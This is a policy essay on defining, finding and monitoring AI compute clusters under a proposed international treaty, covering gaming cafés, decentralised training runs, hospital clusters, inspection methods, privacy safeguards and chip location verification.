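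The organiser of a gaming tournament may supply the computers and would then control them, so they might count together. A short exemption would solve this. In three days, a thousand PCs like those in the example could complete less than 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of a banned run, even if none were used for games. The drafter should also check the largest events. Ten thousand such PCs could in theory pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven days but not in four, so a four-day limit is safer than a week.

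For the café, the drafter could set a higher limit for owners whose chips are all in separate personal computers, each with its own screen and at most a 1 Gbit/s connection. With a limit of 32 H100-equivalents, such an owner could have 75 RTX 5090s and would still need about a year for a banned run. The café would be below this limit, and so would most computer rooms at schools and universities. This exemption is easier to check than one for businesses that say they only offer games, because an inspector can see the desks and screens.

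The link-speed test should measure how fast any one machine can exchange data with another, not the total speed. The university department and nearly every office would then fall outside it, but two halls full of servers with fast connections would still count as one cluster.

The joint-work test should apply only to training AI models, so that Folding@home, film rendering and online games would no longer count as joint work. Applying it to all "AI workloads" would be too broad, because games and rendering software now use small AI models to improve images. The test could also require that the training exceed 10²² FLOP, the point at which the draft starts to monitor training, which would exempt small experiments.

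None of this exempts the render farm, which has more than 32 H100-equivalents in one room under one owner. The drafter could exempt it based on its use, as the November 2026 rule does for systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to recommend products or content, provided the exporter files a report. But an owner can install different software in an afternoon, and a report can't show what the machines do after it is filed. It seems better to keep the farm subject to monitoring, and make that monitoring as light as possible, than to accept the owner's word.

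An owner slightly above the limit may prefer to get rid of some chips, as the café could by selling 23 of its cards. The MIRI draft might prevent this, because it bars governments from splitting up or reassigning chips in a way that takes a covered cluster below the limit. This rule is meant to stop a government from scattering its chips before inspectors arrive. An exception for sales that the authority approves and records would keep that protection and let the café sell its cards.

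### Training over the internet

Counting chips by location assumes that people who train a large model keep the chips close together. They have had good reason to, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Each chip analyses part of the data, makes small changes to the model and shares them with the other chips, often several times a second. If the chips were far apart, they would spend most of their time waiting for each other's changes.

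Researchers have found ways to train a model with less communication between participants. In the methods relevant here, each participant trains a full copy of the model alone for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of the changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses that policy discussions often confuse: a company dividing its training among several of its own data centres, and a community training a model on hardware that belongs to many people.

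#### Company data centres

Companies are interested in splitting training runs across sites because it is easier to get one gigawatt of electricity in each of several places than several gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

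A location rule could cope with this. Each of the dozen sites would draw more than 800 megawatts, enough for over 600,000 H100s at 130 megawatts per 100,000, and would be far above every threshold in the table of definitions. The executive order would not have covered a smaller version, such as two data centres with 60,000 H100s each, because its threshold applied to each building separately. The MIRI draft would cover both data centres, since its limit is 16 H100s.

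#### Open projects

The harder case is a run in which each participant's hardware is below the limit. In 2024, the largest openly published run of this kind produced a model with 10 billion parameters. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports a run roughly seven times that scale, which used a new method to train a model with 72 billion parameters. The run used about a trillion tokens of text and had at most 20 participants at a time, each with its own copy of the model.

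*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the finished model. Participants used ordinary internet connections, could join and leave during training, and did not need anyone's permission. An automatic system assessed their contributions. The model's developers report that it did about as well on standard tests as models of similar size trained in a single data centre. One of those models was Meta's Llama 2, from 2023.

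A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 72 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The largest known run of late 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was more than a thousand times larger. Open projects are therefore not yet much of a concern for a government that wants to stop people from going beyond that frontier, as *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose.

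The run used 43 times the computation at which monitoring begins under the MIRI draft, and 43 percent of the amount at which the ban begins. Inspectors are supposed to approve a run of this size in writing at the training facility, but this one had no facility, and its participants changed from week to week.

The participants' hardware had far more memory than a home PC. With the common training method that needs 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of a 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 1,150 gigabytes, as much memory as 36 RTX 5090s have. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff* gives timings for a server with eight H200 data-centre chips, which has 1,128 gigabytes.

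Such a server counts as eight H100-equivalents and is under both the computing and memory limits of the MIRI draft. If 20 participants each had one, they would have 160 H100-equivalents in total, ten times the computing limit. The joint-work test would cover these servers, but the location and link-speed tests would not. A server with eight B200s would exceed the computing limit by itself, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

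The memory limit that MIRI added in 2026 makes such training runs harder but doesn't prevent them. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for a model of 80 billion parameters. Training a larger one this way would require more memory at each site than the draft allows without monitoring. But developers can save memory, and a smaller model trained on more text can use just as much computing.

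#### The sceptics' conclusion

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats an argument by Mueller as the strongest in the literature against this approach. Mueller regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing, so he argues that governing it would require a state to control all computers that can work together over a network, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper does not go as far, but it warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

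The evidence so far supports only part of the sceptics' argument. Open projects have shown that training no longer needs to happen in one building, but not that it can be done without data-centre hardware, which comes from few manufacturers and leaves sales records. Kryś and colleagues similarly conclude that export controls remain relevant. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if someone trained a competitive large model on thousands of gaming PCs.

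A ban on open projects would also sacrifice their benefits. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised methods to let people contribute to a model without handing over private data, and to keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. The MIRI draft would not restrict such projects below 10²² FLOP, but larger ones would need approval, which they are badly organised to obtain.

### Site, network, owner or joint task

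Counting chips by site is the easiest method to enforce because an inspector can walk through a building and count them. It covers most clusters, since operators save money by keeping servers together, but it can miss an owner whose chips are spread across many small sites.

Fast connections between machines in different buildings are good evidence that the machines form one cluster. Machines with slow connections may now form one too, so a drafter can use link speed to add chips to a count but should not use it to exempt any.

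Counting chips by owner deals with the 63 rooms. An owner could respond by setting up 63 companies, so the definition of an owner has to include parent companies and anyone who acts on the owner's behalf. Similarly, data centres are already asked under the November 2026 rule who directly or indirectly controls their customers.

Adding up all the chips each organisation owns would cover many organisations that pose no threat. A design firm with 2,000 workstations in 30 offices, each with an RTX 4070 Ti Super, has 356 H100-equivalents in total but only about 12 in each office. It makes sense to count such workstations office by office, and to add up only data-centre chips across all of an owner's sites.

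Under an overall limit of 16 H100-equivalents, a group of five hospitals with one eight-chip H100 server each, bought so that patient records stay in the building, would have 40 and come under monitoring. Raising the limit to 48 for owners with several sites would exempt the hospitals, but it would also allow an owner who ignored the ban to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in eight months instead of two years. A drafter who mainly fears secret training should keep the limit at 16, and one who mainly wants to protect hospitals and universities should raise it.

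Counting chips together when they work on the same task is the only approach that covers strangers who jointly train a model. It is also the hardest to enforce, because the chips look the same whatever they are doing. It works best as a prohibition on participants, who know what they have joined.

A definition that combines these approaches would count chips together in any of these cases:

- One owner keeps them at one site, or an operator houses them in a building run for computers.
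- One owner has them at several sites and they are data-centre chips.
- They are in machines that can exchange data with one another at more than 25 Gbit/s.
- Their owners, however many there are, use them together for a training run above 10²² FLOP.

The exemptions for short events and for personal computers at desks would apply only to the first case. The café, the gaming event, the university department and the volunteer project could all continue, but the render farm could not.

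Rented chips need one more provision, because a customer can divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this compute structuring and compares it to splitting a bank deposit to stay below the reporting threshold. The November 2026 rule is vulnerable to this because data centres owned by unrelated companies are not usually linked. Under the MIRI draft, practically every cloud data centre would already be a monitored facility, but inspectors would still have to compare each customer's records across facilities. Otherwise, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could look like a hundred smaller, permitted runs.

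An open project like Covenant-72B has to advertise for participants, so the authority could find it by reading its announcements. To find a secret group whose members each had a single server, the authority would have to rely on sales records and informants, as it would for any other small cluster.

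## Moving larger clusters into monitored facilities and protecting their users' data

Suppose a hospital research group keeps 24 H100s in its basement, in three servers of eight. They cost about $750,000 at 2025 prices. The group trains models to read scans and doctors' notes, and it bought its own machines so that patient records would stay in the building. It also analyses unpublished data for a drug company, under a contract that forbids sharing the data. Scher and colleagues use a cluster of this size as their example of one that must be in a monitored facility.

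The group poses little risk. Running continuously at half their peak 8-bit speed, its chips would take 16 months to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. The hospital could get below the limit by selling one server, if the drafter allows recorded sales, but it would lose a third of its computing. If it keeps all three servers, it has to register them, accept monitoring and probably send them elsewhere.

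### Finding the cluster

On the first day of the agreement, every owner above the limit would have to report to its own government. A hospital would probably comply, but other owners may not. Scher and colleagues rate eleven ways of finding chips. For a cluster of 16 H100s, they consider four very useful to domestic authorities: compulsory reporting, payments to owners who come forward, sting operations and monitoring of the black market.

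They rate sales records, interviews and inspections as only somewhat useful at that size. Chip makers and server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro would hand over several years of records. These would probably lead an official to the hospital, but they would miss chips that changed hands illegally, and the team estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Interviews work better for large sites, which need builders, cooling engineers and suppliers, than for the hospital, where perhaps three people know exactly what is in the server room.

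Electricity records would not help either, because a hospital uses far more power than its 24 chips do.

Payments are more promising because they give the owner a reason to cooperate. The government could buy the chips, or let the owner keep them in a monitored facility and subsidise the electricity. It could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. If the US government forced owners to give up their chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay for them anyway.

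### Immediate or staged deadlines

The MIRI document contains two timetables. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find, list and move every covered cluster. An appendix has them start with the largest clusters and allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. Most AI chips are in a few very large sites, so officials could register most of the chips quickly even if they took much longer to reach smaller clusters such as a hospital's.

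Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged timetable gives governments more opportunity to hide chips. The table compares the appendix's dates with how long a cluster would need to complete a banned run.

| H100-equivalents | Authorities should have found it by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 10,000 | Day 10 | 28 hours |
| Just under 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 days |
| Just under 100 | Year 2 | 117 days |
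| 24 | Year 2 | 16 months |

In every row, an owner who stayed hidden could finish a banned run before the deadline. With a single deadline of 120 days, an owner with 24 H100s could complete only a quarter of such a run. But the team expects moving the chips to take longer than finding them, because somebody may first have to build space for them.

A drafter can set separate deadlines for reporting, sealing and moving. From the first day, the hospital would need permission to move or sell any of its chips, and it could have 30 days to report them. Inspectors could count the chips, seal the server cases and fit a power meter within 120 days. The move could then wait up to two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already has more than 23,000 seals in place. An owner who never reports would still benefit if the search for unreported chips is slow,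 but the later moving deadline would not help that owner any further.

### Registering and moving the chips

The hospital would record its chips, and how they connect to one another, in the coalition's register. Ordinary maintenance would then be slower. Under the draft, a failed H100 still counts as a working chip until the authority certifies its destruction. Returning it to the manufacturer would count as a transfer, which requires two weeks' notice and approval. A drafter could avoid this delay by approving repairs in advance, provided the manufacturer records each serial number.

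The appendix requires clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move to larger sites, but the notes to the treaty text say only that moving may be necessary. If the hospital's servers have to move, inspectors can travel with them and check the custody records at both sites.

The rule applies to chips, so the disks with patient records don't have to move. The hospital could remove them before the move and later send encrypted records over the internet for each job. But if the group has 200 terabytes of scans, sending them once would take about 19 days at 1 Gbit/s or two days at 10 Gbit/s. The group would probably end up keeping a copy at the facility, even though it bought its own machines to avoid doing that.

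#### Monitoring the chips where they are

The drafter could instead let the hospital register its own server room as a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues cite the two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant as a precedent for continuous government monitoring. Permanent staff make no sense here, because two inspectors at $150,000 a year each would cost $300,000 a year, or 40 percent of the price of the hospital's chips.

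Seals, a meter and a visit every 90 days would be enough for a cluster this small. Inspectors would come five times before the hospital could complete a banned run, even if it used its chips for nothing else. The difficulty is the number of such places, since a country with 5,000 of them would need 20,000 visits a year, or 100 teams making 200 visits each. An inspectorate that size would be large but not impossible, and the government would not have to pay for new buildings.

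On-site monitoring seems better for owners only slightly above the threshold who have a good reason to keep their data at home. It becomes less suitable as clusters grow, because an owner with 100 H100s could do most of a banned run between two visits.

### What monitoring reveals

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices on the network, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They expect that determined owners could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but they work poorly for small clusters because few people need to know about a violation.

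Their study deals with thousands of chips running for months. The hospital is far below that scale, and Baker and colleagues warn that checking small uses would take more precise and more intrusive methods. The table lists the main methods for checking what chips are doing, from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What a monitor can conclude | What the hospital reveals | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
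| Chip counts and power | Which chips are present and roughly how much they run | The size of its cluster and its working hours | Usable now |
| Network traffic | Whether servers exchange data as they would in training | When it works and how much data it moves | Mostly designs |
| Workload classification | Whether a chip is probably training a model or running one | The kind of work on each chip | Good results in laboratory tests |
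| Re-running samples | Whether declared work really took place | The code, model and records in each sample | Unsolved technical problems |
| Inspection of code and data | What a model learned from and by what method | Everything the inspector sees | Possible now with human inspectors |

#### Chip counts and power

An inspector can count chips in an afternoon, and a meter then shows how much they run. The chip count and the meter reading together set an upper limit on the computing done. At the speed assumed above, the hospital's 24 chips can do at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a day.

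If the meter leaves 5 percent of a site's computing unexplained, the unexplained share in the hospital is little more than one H100, which would take about 27 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 10,000 H100s, it is 500 chips, enough to complete a banned run in 23 days. If the government gathers hundreds of small clusters in one hall, it therefore needs to meter each owner's servers separately, because one meter for the whole hall could miss a banned run.

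#### Network traffic

Chips that train a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. The draft would therefore let the authority require slow connections, so that the chips could run models but not easily train them. This would not suit the hospital, which lawfully trains models. A device on the network would also miss training inside a single server, because its eight chips communicate over internal links.

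Any device that copied the traffic would capture patient records unless the hospital had encrypted them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that stores only the time and a hash of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matches the stored hashes. So far the gateway is only a schematic design.

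#### Workload classification

Two recent experiments show that a monitor can often recognise training without seeing any code or data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a program that learned to tell training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The program was correct 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other runs as training. Against the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

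Those results assume the readings are genuine, but an owner who controls the software could invent them or replay old ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for signs of activity in how quickly a chip completes set tasks. A monitor can also measure the chip from outside.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. Training stands out because the chip's power draw changes when it updates the model's parameters.

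The experiment also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. After learning from other disguises, the classifier detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed brief, partial updates into long stretches of ordinary use, and was detected 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that flags a short dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The experiment used a single chip, so it does not show how well the method would work on the hospital's three servers.

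The inspector also needs more than classification, because the hospital may lawfully train small models. Suppose the probe shows that the chips spent 60 percent of a 90-day period training. They could have trained hundreds of small models, or done one run of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is large enough to fall under the draft's post-training ban. To tell which, the inspector has to know whether each job started afresh or continued an earlier one. The inspector would not need to know this if the total were below 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring of training begins.

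The readings themselves can reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders recovered a model's design, its parameters and even users' text from physical signals. Their own classifier worked nearly as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second instead of 10 million. A rule could therefore limit how often the probe takes readings and have it report only the type of work. Nobody should assume that this removes the risk until someone has tested whether patient data can be extracted from the less frequent readings.

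#### Re-running samples

The hospital could declare each job and save copies of the model at intervals. The authority would pick some intervals at random, repeat the work on chips it trusts and compare the results. If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the authority checks *n* of them, its chance of finding at least one false interval is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 50 checks, the authority has a 92 percent chance of catching an owner who falsifies 5 percent of the intervals, but only about a 40 percent chance of catching one who falsifies 1 percent.

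Each check requires the hospital to hand over the code, the model and the patient records for that interval. Baker and colleagues also list unsolved technical problems. An owner might design code and data to pass a partial check, and the same job can give slightly different results each time it runs.

#### Code and data

The draft's review of code and data begins at 10²² FLOP, and the hospital could often stay below that threshold. Training a model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of doctors' notes takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 6 percent of the threshold. Adapting an openly released model with 70 billion parameters to 25 billion tokens of notes would slightly exceed it.

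In that case the authority's staff would read the records under supervision. The draft calls for a log of their access and protection against copying, and it bars inspectors from removing storage devices. But the authority may also ask for copies of the model during and after training. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a copy can contain parts of patient records even if the records never leave the site.

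### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. Nvidia offers it on its Hopper and Blackwell chips (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). The H100 is a Hopper chip, so the hospital's hardware already supports it.

Before sending any records, the hospital would ask the remote machine for a signed statement of the software it has loaded. If the hospital had approved that software, it would release the key to its data. The facility's staff could switch the machine off but could not read the records.

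The authority still needs to learn something about the work, but encryption alone would hide it from the inspector too. Both sides would therefore examine a checking program in advance and run it inside the protected area. The program would output only the agreed answer, such as whether the run stayed below 10²² FLOP. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated this kind of exchange with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Each organisation could inspect the code that ran on its private data without showing the data to the others.

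Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. He would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China, because its designers did not have such opponents in mind. This limitation is serious under the MIRI draft because the inspectors would come from those two countries. Physical access makes an attack easier. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment.

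Most patient records are probably of medium value to a foreign government. The genetic data of a large population, or the records of a hospital that treats soldiers and ministers, may be much more valuable.

### Inspecting data inside the hospital

The hospital could also keep its records on site and let inspectors read them there, on a computer with no outside connection. This suits a group that also has its chips on site. If the chips have moved to a monitored facility, the inspector has to know that the records on the screen are the ones those chips used.

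*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) solves this with cryptographic commitments, which are similar to hashes but also hide the data from anyone who tries to guess it. The facility's equipment records a commitment when training begins. If the hospital later shows the inspector different records, they will not match the commitment.

Human inspectors remember what they read. Harack points out that a checking program, unlike a person, can be examined completely and written to keep nothing. He and his colleagues therefore propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The hospital would send its encrypted records there, and a program would confirm that they matched the commitment and run the tests without either side seeing the other's secrets.

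No such data centre exists yet. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not today verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Simple devices outside the chips might take months to develop, while new features inside the chips would take years.

An agreement that came into force soon would therefore have to rely on people and meters. If these were not enough, the hospital would have to switch its chips off, and its doctors would lose any models they use to read scans.

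### Patient confidentiality and trade secrets

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) already lets a hospital use a cloud company to handle patient records if the company signs a contract that limits what it does with them and obliges it to report breaches. A hospital may also disclose records without the patient's consent when a law requires it, so Congress could authorise inspections. But HIPAA binds health-care organisations, insurers and their contractors, and it would generally not bind an inspector who had received the records lawfully. The new rule therefore has to set out the inspector's duties.

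A European hospital would also have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives health data special protection and restricts transfers to countries outside the European Union and to international organisations. The GDPR counts any body that countries set up by agreement as an international organisation, so the restrictions would apply to transfers to the coalition's technical body. Replacing names with codes would help only a little, because a rare disease and a date of birth can be enough to identify someone.

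Scher and colleagues mention health information and trade secrets among the things their access rules should protect, but those rules apply to the review of training data. For chip monitoring, the draft varies the methods by how sensitive a site is for national security, so a military data centre might admit fewer foreign inspectors. A hospital could not ask for the same treatment to protect its patients' data, so the drafter should add personal data as a ground for it.

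The drug company's data need different protection because the company mainly fears that a competitor will read them, whereas patients are harmed if anyone reads their records. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty, and a drafter can copy that clause. A rule barring inspectors from working for a competing firm for some years afterwards would also be wise, since a chemist who has seen a promising compound can use the idea without disclosing a document.

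### Many users under one roof

A facility that holds 1,000 H100s in clusters the size of the hospital's would serve about 40 organisations, and one break-in could expose all their data. A similar breach happened in 2024, when criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the United States, and exposed the data of about 190 million people.

A professional data centre may still be safer than a hospital basement, because it can afford guards and full-time security staff. The risk depends largely on who holds the encryption keys. One dishonest employee can expose everyone's data if the operator holds all the keys. But if 40 organisations each encrypt their own data and keep the keys on their own premises, a thief who gets into the building has to break each organisation's encryption separately.

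The facilities might also become military targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to monitor and, in a crisis, to strike. A strike could destroy the data stored there, so the hospital should not keep its only copy of anything in such a facility.

### Whether this is just cloud computing

Scher and colleagues' comparison with cloud customers is a good answer to the practical objection to moving the chips. Researchers at many hospitals rent chips, log in from their desks and never see the hardware.

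The comparison with cloud computing is a weaker answer to the objection about confidentiality, because a hospital has more power over its cloud provider than it would have over an inspector. It chooses the provider, can sue it in a local court and can leave if it loses trust, and the provider would lose business if it leaked patient records. The hospital could not replace an inspector, who answers to a government that may be a rival, works under whatever immunity the agreement grants, and has a duty to find out what the customer is doing.

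Cloud providers could still act as intermediaries between the hospital and foreign governments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers help regulate AI as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers" (quoted in Rahman and Tajdari). The provider would keep detailed records of the hospital's use and pass on only what the rule required. But the proposal was for regulating companies, and a foreign government would have less reason to believe a provider in another country. Seals, independent meters and commitments would let that government check the provider's reports without reading the hospital's files.

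### Safeguards to write into the rule

The MIRI draft leaves most monitoring methods to the coalition's technical body, which could change them later. The methods may need to change, but an owner's basic protections should be in the rule itself:

- Inspectors start with chip counts and power. They may use a more intrusive method only if they give a written reason, such as training hours that the declared jobs don't explain.
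- An owner of fewer than, say, 50 H100-equivalents may keep them on site with seals, a meter and regular visits.
- Owners encrypt their own data and hold the keys. Each owner's servers have a separate meter.
- Sensors record no more detail than classification needs, and the authority deletes raw readings after a fixed period.
- A reviewer from the owner's own country examines personal data first. Foreign inspectors receive the test results and commitments, and see records only if these conflict with the declaration.
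- Copies of models stay at the facility, because they may contain personal data.
- Nobody may use the information for policing, taxation, trade or intelligence. The draft needs an explicit limit here, since it lets the technical body share information about declared training runs with the United States and China.
- The authority reports any breach promptly and compensates those affected. It also pays for the move and for a fast enough connection.
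- Before switching off chips that doctors rely on, the authority gives the hospital time to arrange a replacement, unless it has evidence of a banned run.

Review by a domestic official is the hardest of these safeguards to negotiate. It protects patients well, but a government that wanted to cheat could appoint reviewers who would help it. Other countries can accept that risk for the hospital's 24 chips, but probably not for a site with 10,000, which could complete a banned run in 28 hours. The drafter should therefore limit this safeguard to small clusters until something like the neutral data centre exists.

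## Deciding what to ask of owners below the line

Anyone who assembles an illegal cluster starts below the line, with one server or a few gaming cards, so the authority has some reason to track chips it does not inspect. But nearly all of these chips belong to people who play games, edit films or do small-scale research, and thieves or officials could misuse any records the authority keeps on these people.

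The table lists the duties a drafter could impose, from lightest to heaviest.

| Duty | What it can detect | What it records about a private person | Who could misuse the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing by itself | Nothing | Nobody |
| Seller records of large purchases | One buyer collecting many chips from one seller | Name, address and what the person bought | Thieves and dishonest shop staff |
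| Buyer identification | Purchases split among sellers, if they share records | Proof of identity and intended use | Identity thieves and business rivals |
| Registration of each chip | Chips that change hands and collect with one owner | Every chip the person owns | Burglars, and officials looking for people with powerful computers |
| Location verification | A chip that has left its approved country | Rough location, internet address and hours of use | Police, spies and whoever runs the system |
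| Controls built into the chip | Forbidden connections or use, which the chip may also block | Possibly what the machine is doing | Whoever holds or steals the keys |

If owners below the line have no duties, the authority depends on tips and police work. Shops keep invoices for tax and warranty claims, so police who already suspect someone can check what that person bought. But nobody would look at the invoices before a suspicion arises, and someone who sets up 38 RTX 5090s at home, just enough to exceed the limit, may have no colleagues to report it.

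### Sales above one H100-equivalent

The MIRI draft asks for slightly more. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice new clusters forming. In notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the team considers requiring people to register all such chips and sales, but decides against it. It expects few chips to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the large clusters, and it relies on whistleblowers to report new clusters. The expectation that few chips will be unaccounted for is sound for data-centre chips but weaker for gaming cards, since millions of those will stay outside any catalogue.

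The draft's notes leave unclear whether the threshold of one H100-equivalent applies to each chip or to the whole sale. If it applies to each chip, no current gaming card would count. Nvidia's fastest, the RTX 5090, scores 0.42, so a successor would have to be 2.4 times as fast. Someone could buy 500 RTX 5090s without any government having to take notice. If it applies to the whole sale, two RTX 5090s stay below the threshold at 0.85, and three exceed it at 1.27.

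The second reading is better, but it would let a buyer collect 17 H100s, one per sale, without passing the threshold, because a single H100 equals one H100-equivalent and does not exceed it. A threshold of 15,000 TPP per sale would cover a single H100 or H200 and still exclude anyone who buys one or two gaming cards.

A buyer can also avoid a recorded sale by splitting a large order. Collecting 38 RTX 5090s this way would take 19 purchases of two cards each. If the threshold were four H100-equivalents, it would take five, because up to nine cards at a time would go unrecorded. The lower threshold makes splitting more work and easier for a shop to notice, but it also means recording sales to freelancers who build a workstation with three or four cards.

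The European Union's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors, chemicals that people can use to make bombs, is a useful model. Sellers must report suspicious transactions, including orders for unusual quantities, within 24 hours. They also check the identity of professional customers who buy the most restricted chemicals, and keep those details for 18 months. A chip seller could keep its own records of large sales and report only the suspicious ones. Officials would need a reason to see the other records, and could not browse a national list of people who own powerful computers.

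### Knowing who the buyer is

Seller records are of little use if the buyer gives a false name, so the next step is a know-your-customer check. US licences for chip exports to China already go further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that licensees must document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. It predicts that these duties will be hard to enforce, because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

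Erich Grunewald, a researcher interviewed for Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes smugglers using shell companies to import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them to China. The companies then disappear. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

The smaller cases are more relevant to a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments through South-East Asia and layers of company ownership. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the university purchases between July 2025 and January 2026 totalled 56 chips worth $1.7 million, which were part of much larger contracts with several suppliers.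 If all 56 were H100s, they would be enough for three clusters above the line.

The same investigation found $13.4 million of chips routed through South-East Asia, including some described only as "AD102-series". Nvidia uses the AD102 design in both the RTX 4090 and server cards. A seller's record should give the exact model, because the chip design alone doesn't show whether the buyer got gaming cards.

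Identity checks create a new risk for private buyers, because the seller's records could leak. In 2020 hackers published the names, home addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, and some of those customers then received threats. Burglars could use a similar list to find homes with several $2,000 graphics cards. Sellers should check identity only for purchases above the recording threshold, and they don't need to keep a copy of the identity document afterwards.

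### A register of every chip

Somebody could avoid both kinds of record by buying 38 used cards from 38 strangers. To catch this, the authority would need a register of serial numbers that owners update whenever a card changes hands.

Such a register would soon fill with errors. Suppose a country has ten million gaming cards and a tenth of them change owners each year. If 2 percent of those sales go unreported, the register gains 20,000 wrong entries a year, enough cards for more than 500 illegal clusters. Officials could not investigate them all, and most would be cases where someone forgot to fill in a form. The authority would also have a record of every gaming PC in the country, but the list would be too unreliable to find the few buyers it is looking for.

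A register of data-centre chips makes more sense, even for owners below the line. Few individuals own such chips, and universities and hospitals keep inventories anyway. With a register, the authority could see when a company with one eight-chip server buys a second and a third. It would also save time finding old chips if it later wanted to fit them with new security features.

### Timing a chip's reply

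A register contains only what owners report. Location verification gets some information from the chip itself. Engineers could use satellite positioning, but AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that people can fake GPS signals, and that the real ones often can't get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers timing the most promising alternative. It works like this:

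1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place, such as Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied.
4. The server calculates how far away the chip could be at most.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

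Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Hainan, China's southern island province, is roughly 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. Radio links can be faster than fibre, but even at the full speed of light, a chip that replied in four milliseconds would be within 600 kilometres.

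The calculation gives an upper limit on distance. The chip is usually closer because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 25 milliseconds to reply, the calculation shows only that it is within 2,500 kilometres of the server, which does not rule out China. The operator would then need another landmark or a better connection. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting its key and using it on a machine near the server.

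Round-trip timing is accurate enough to distinguish many countries but not buildings. Moving a chip five kilometres changes the round-trip time by 0.05 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays easily hide. An inspector can't determine from timing alone whether 17 H100s are illegally in one room or legally spread among 17 owners across a city.

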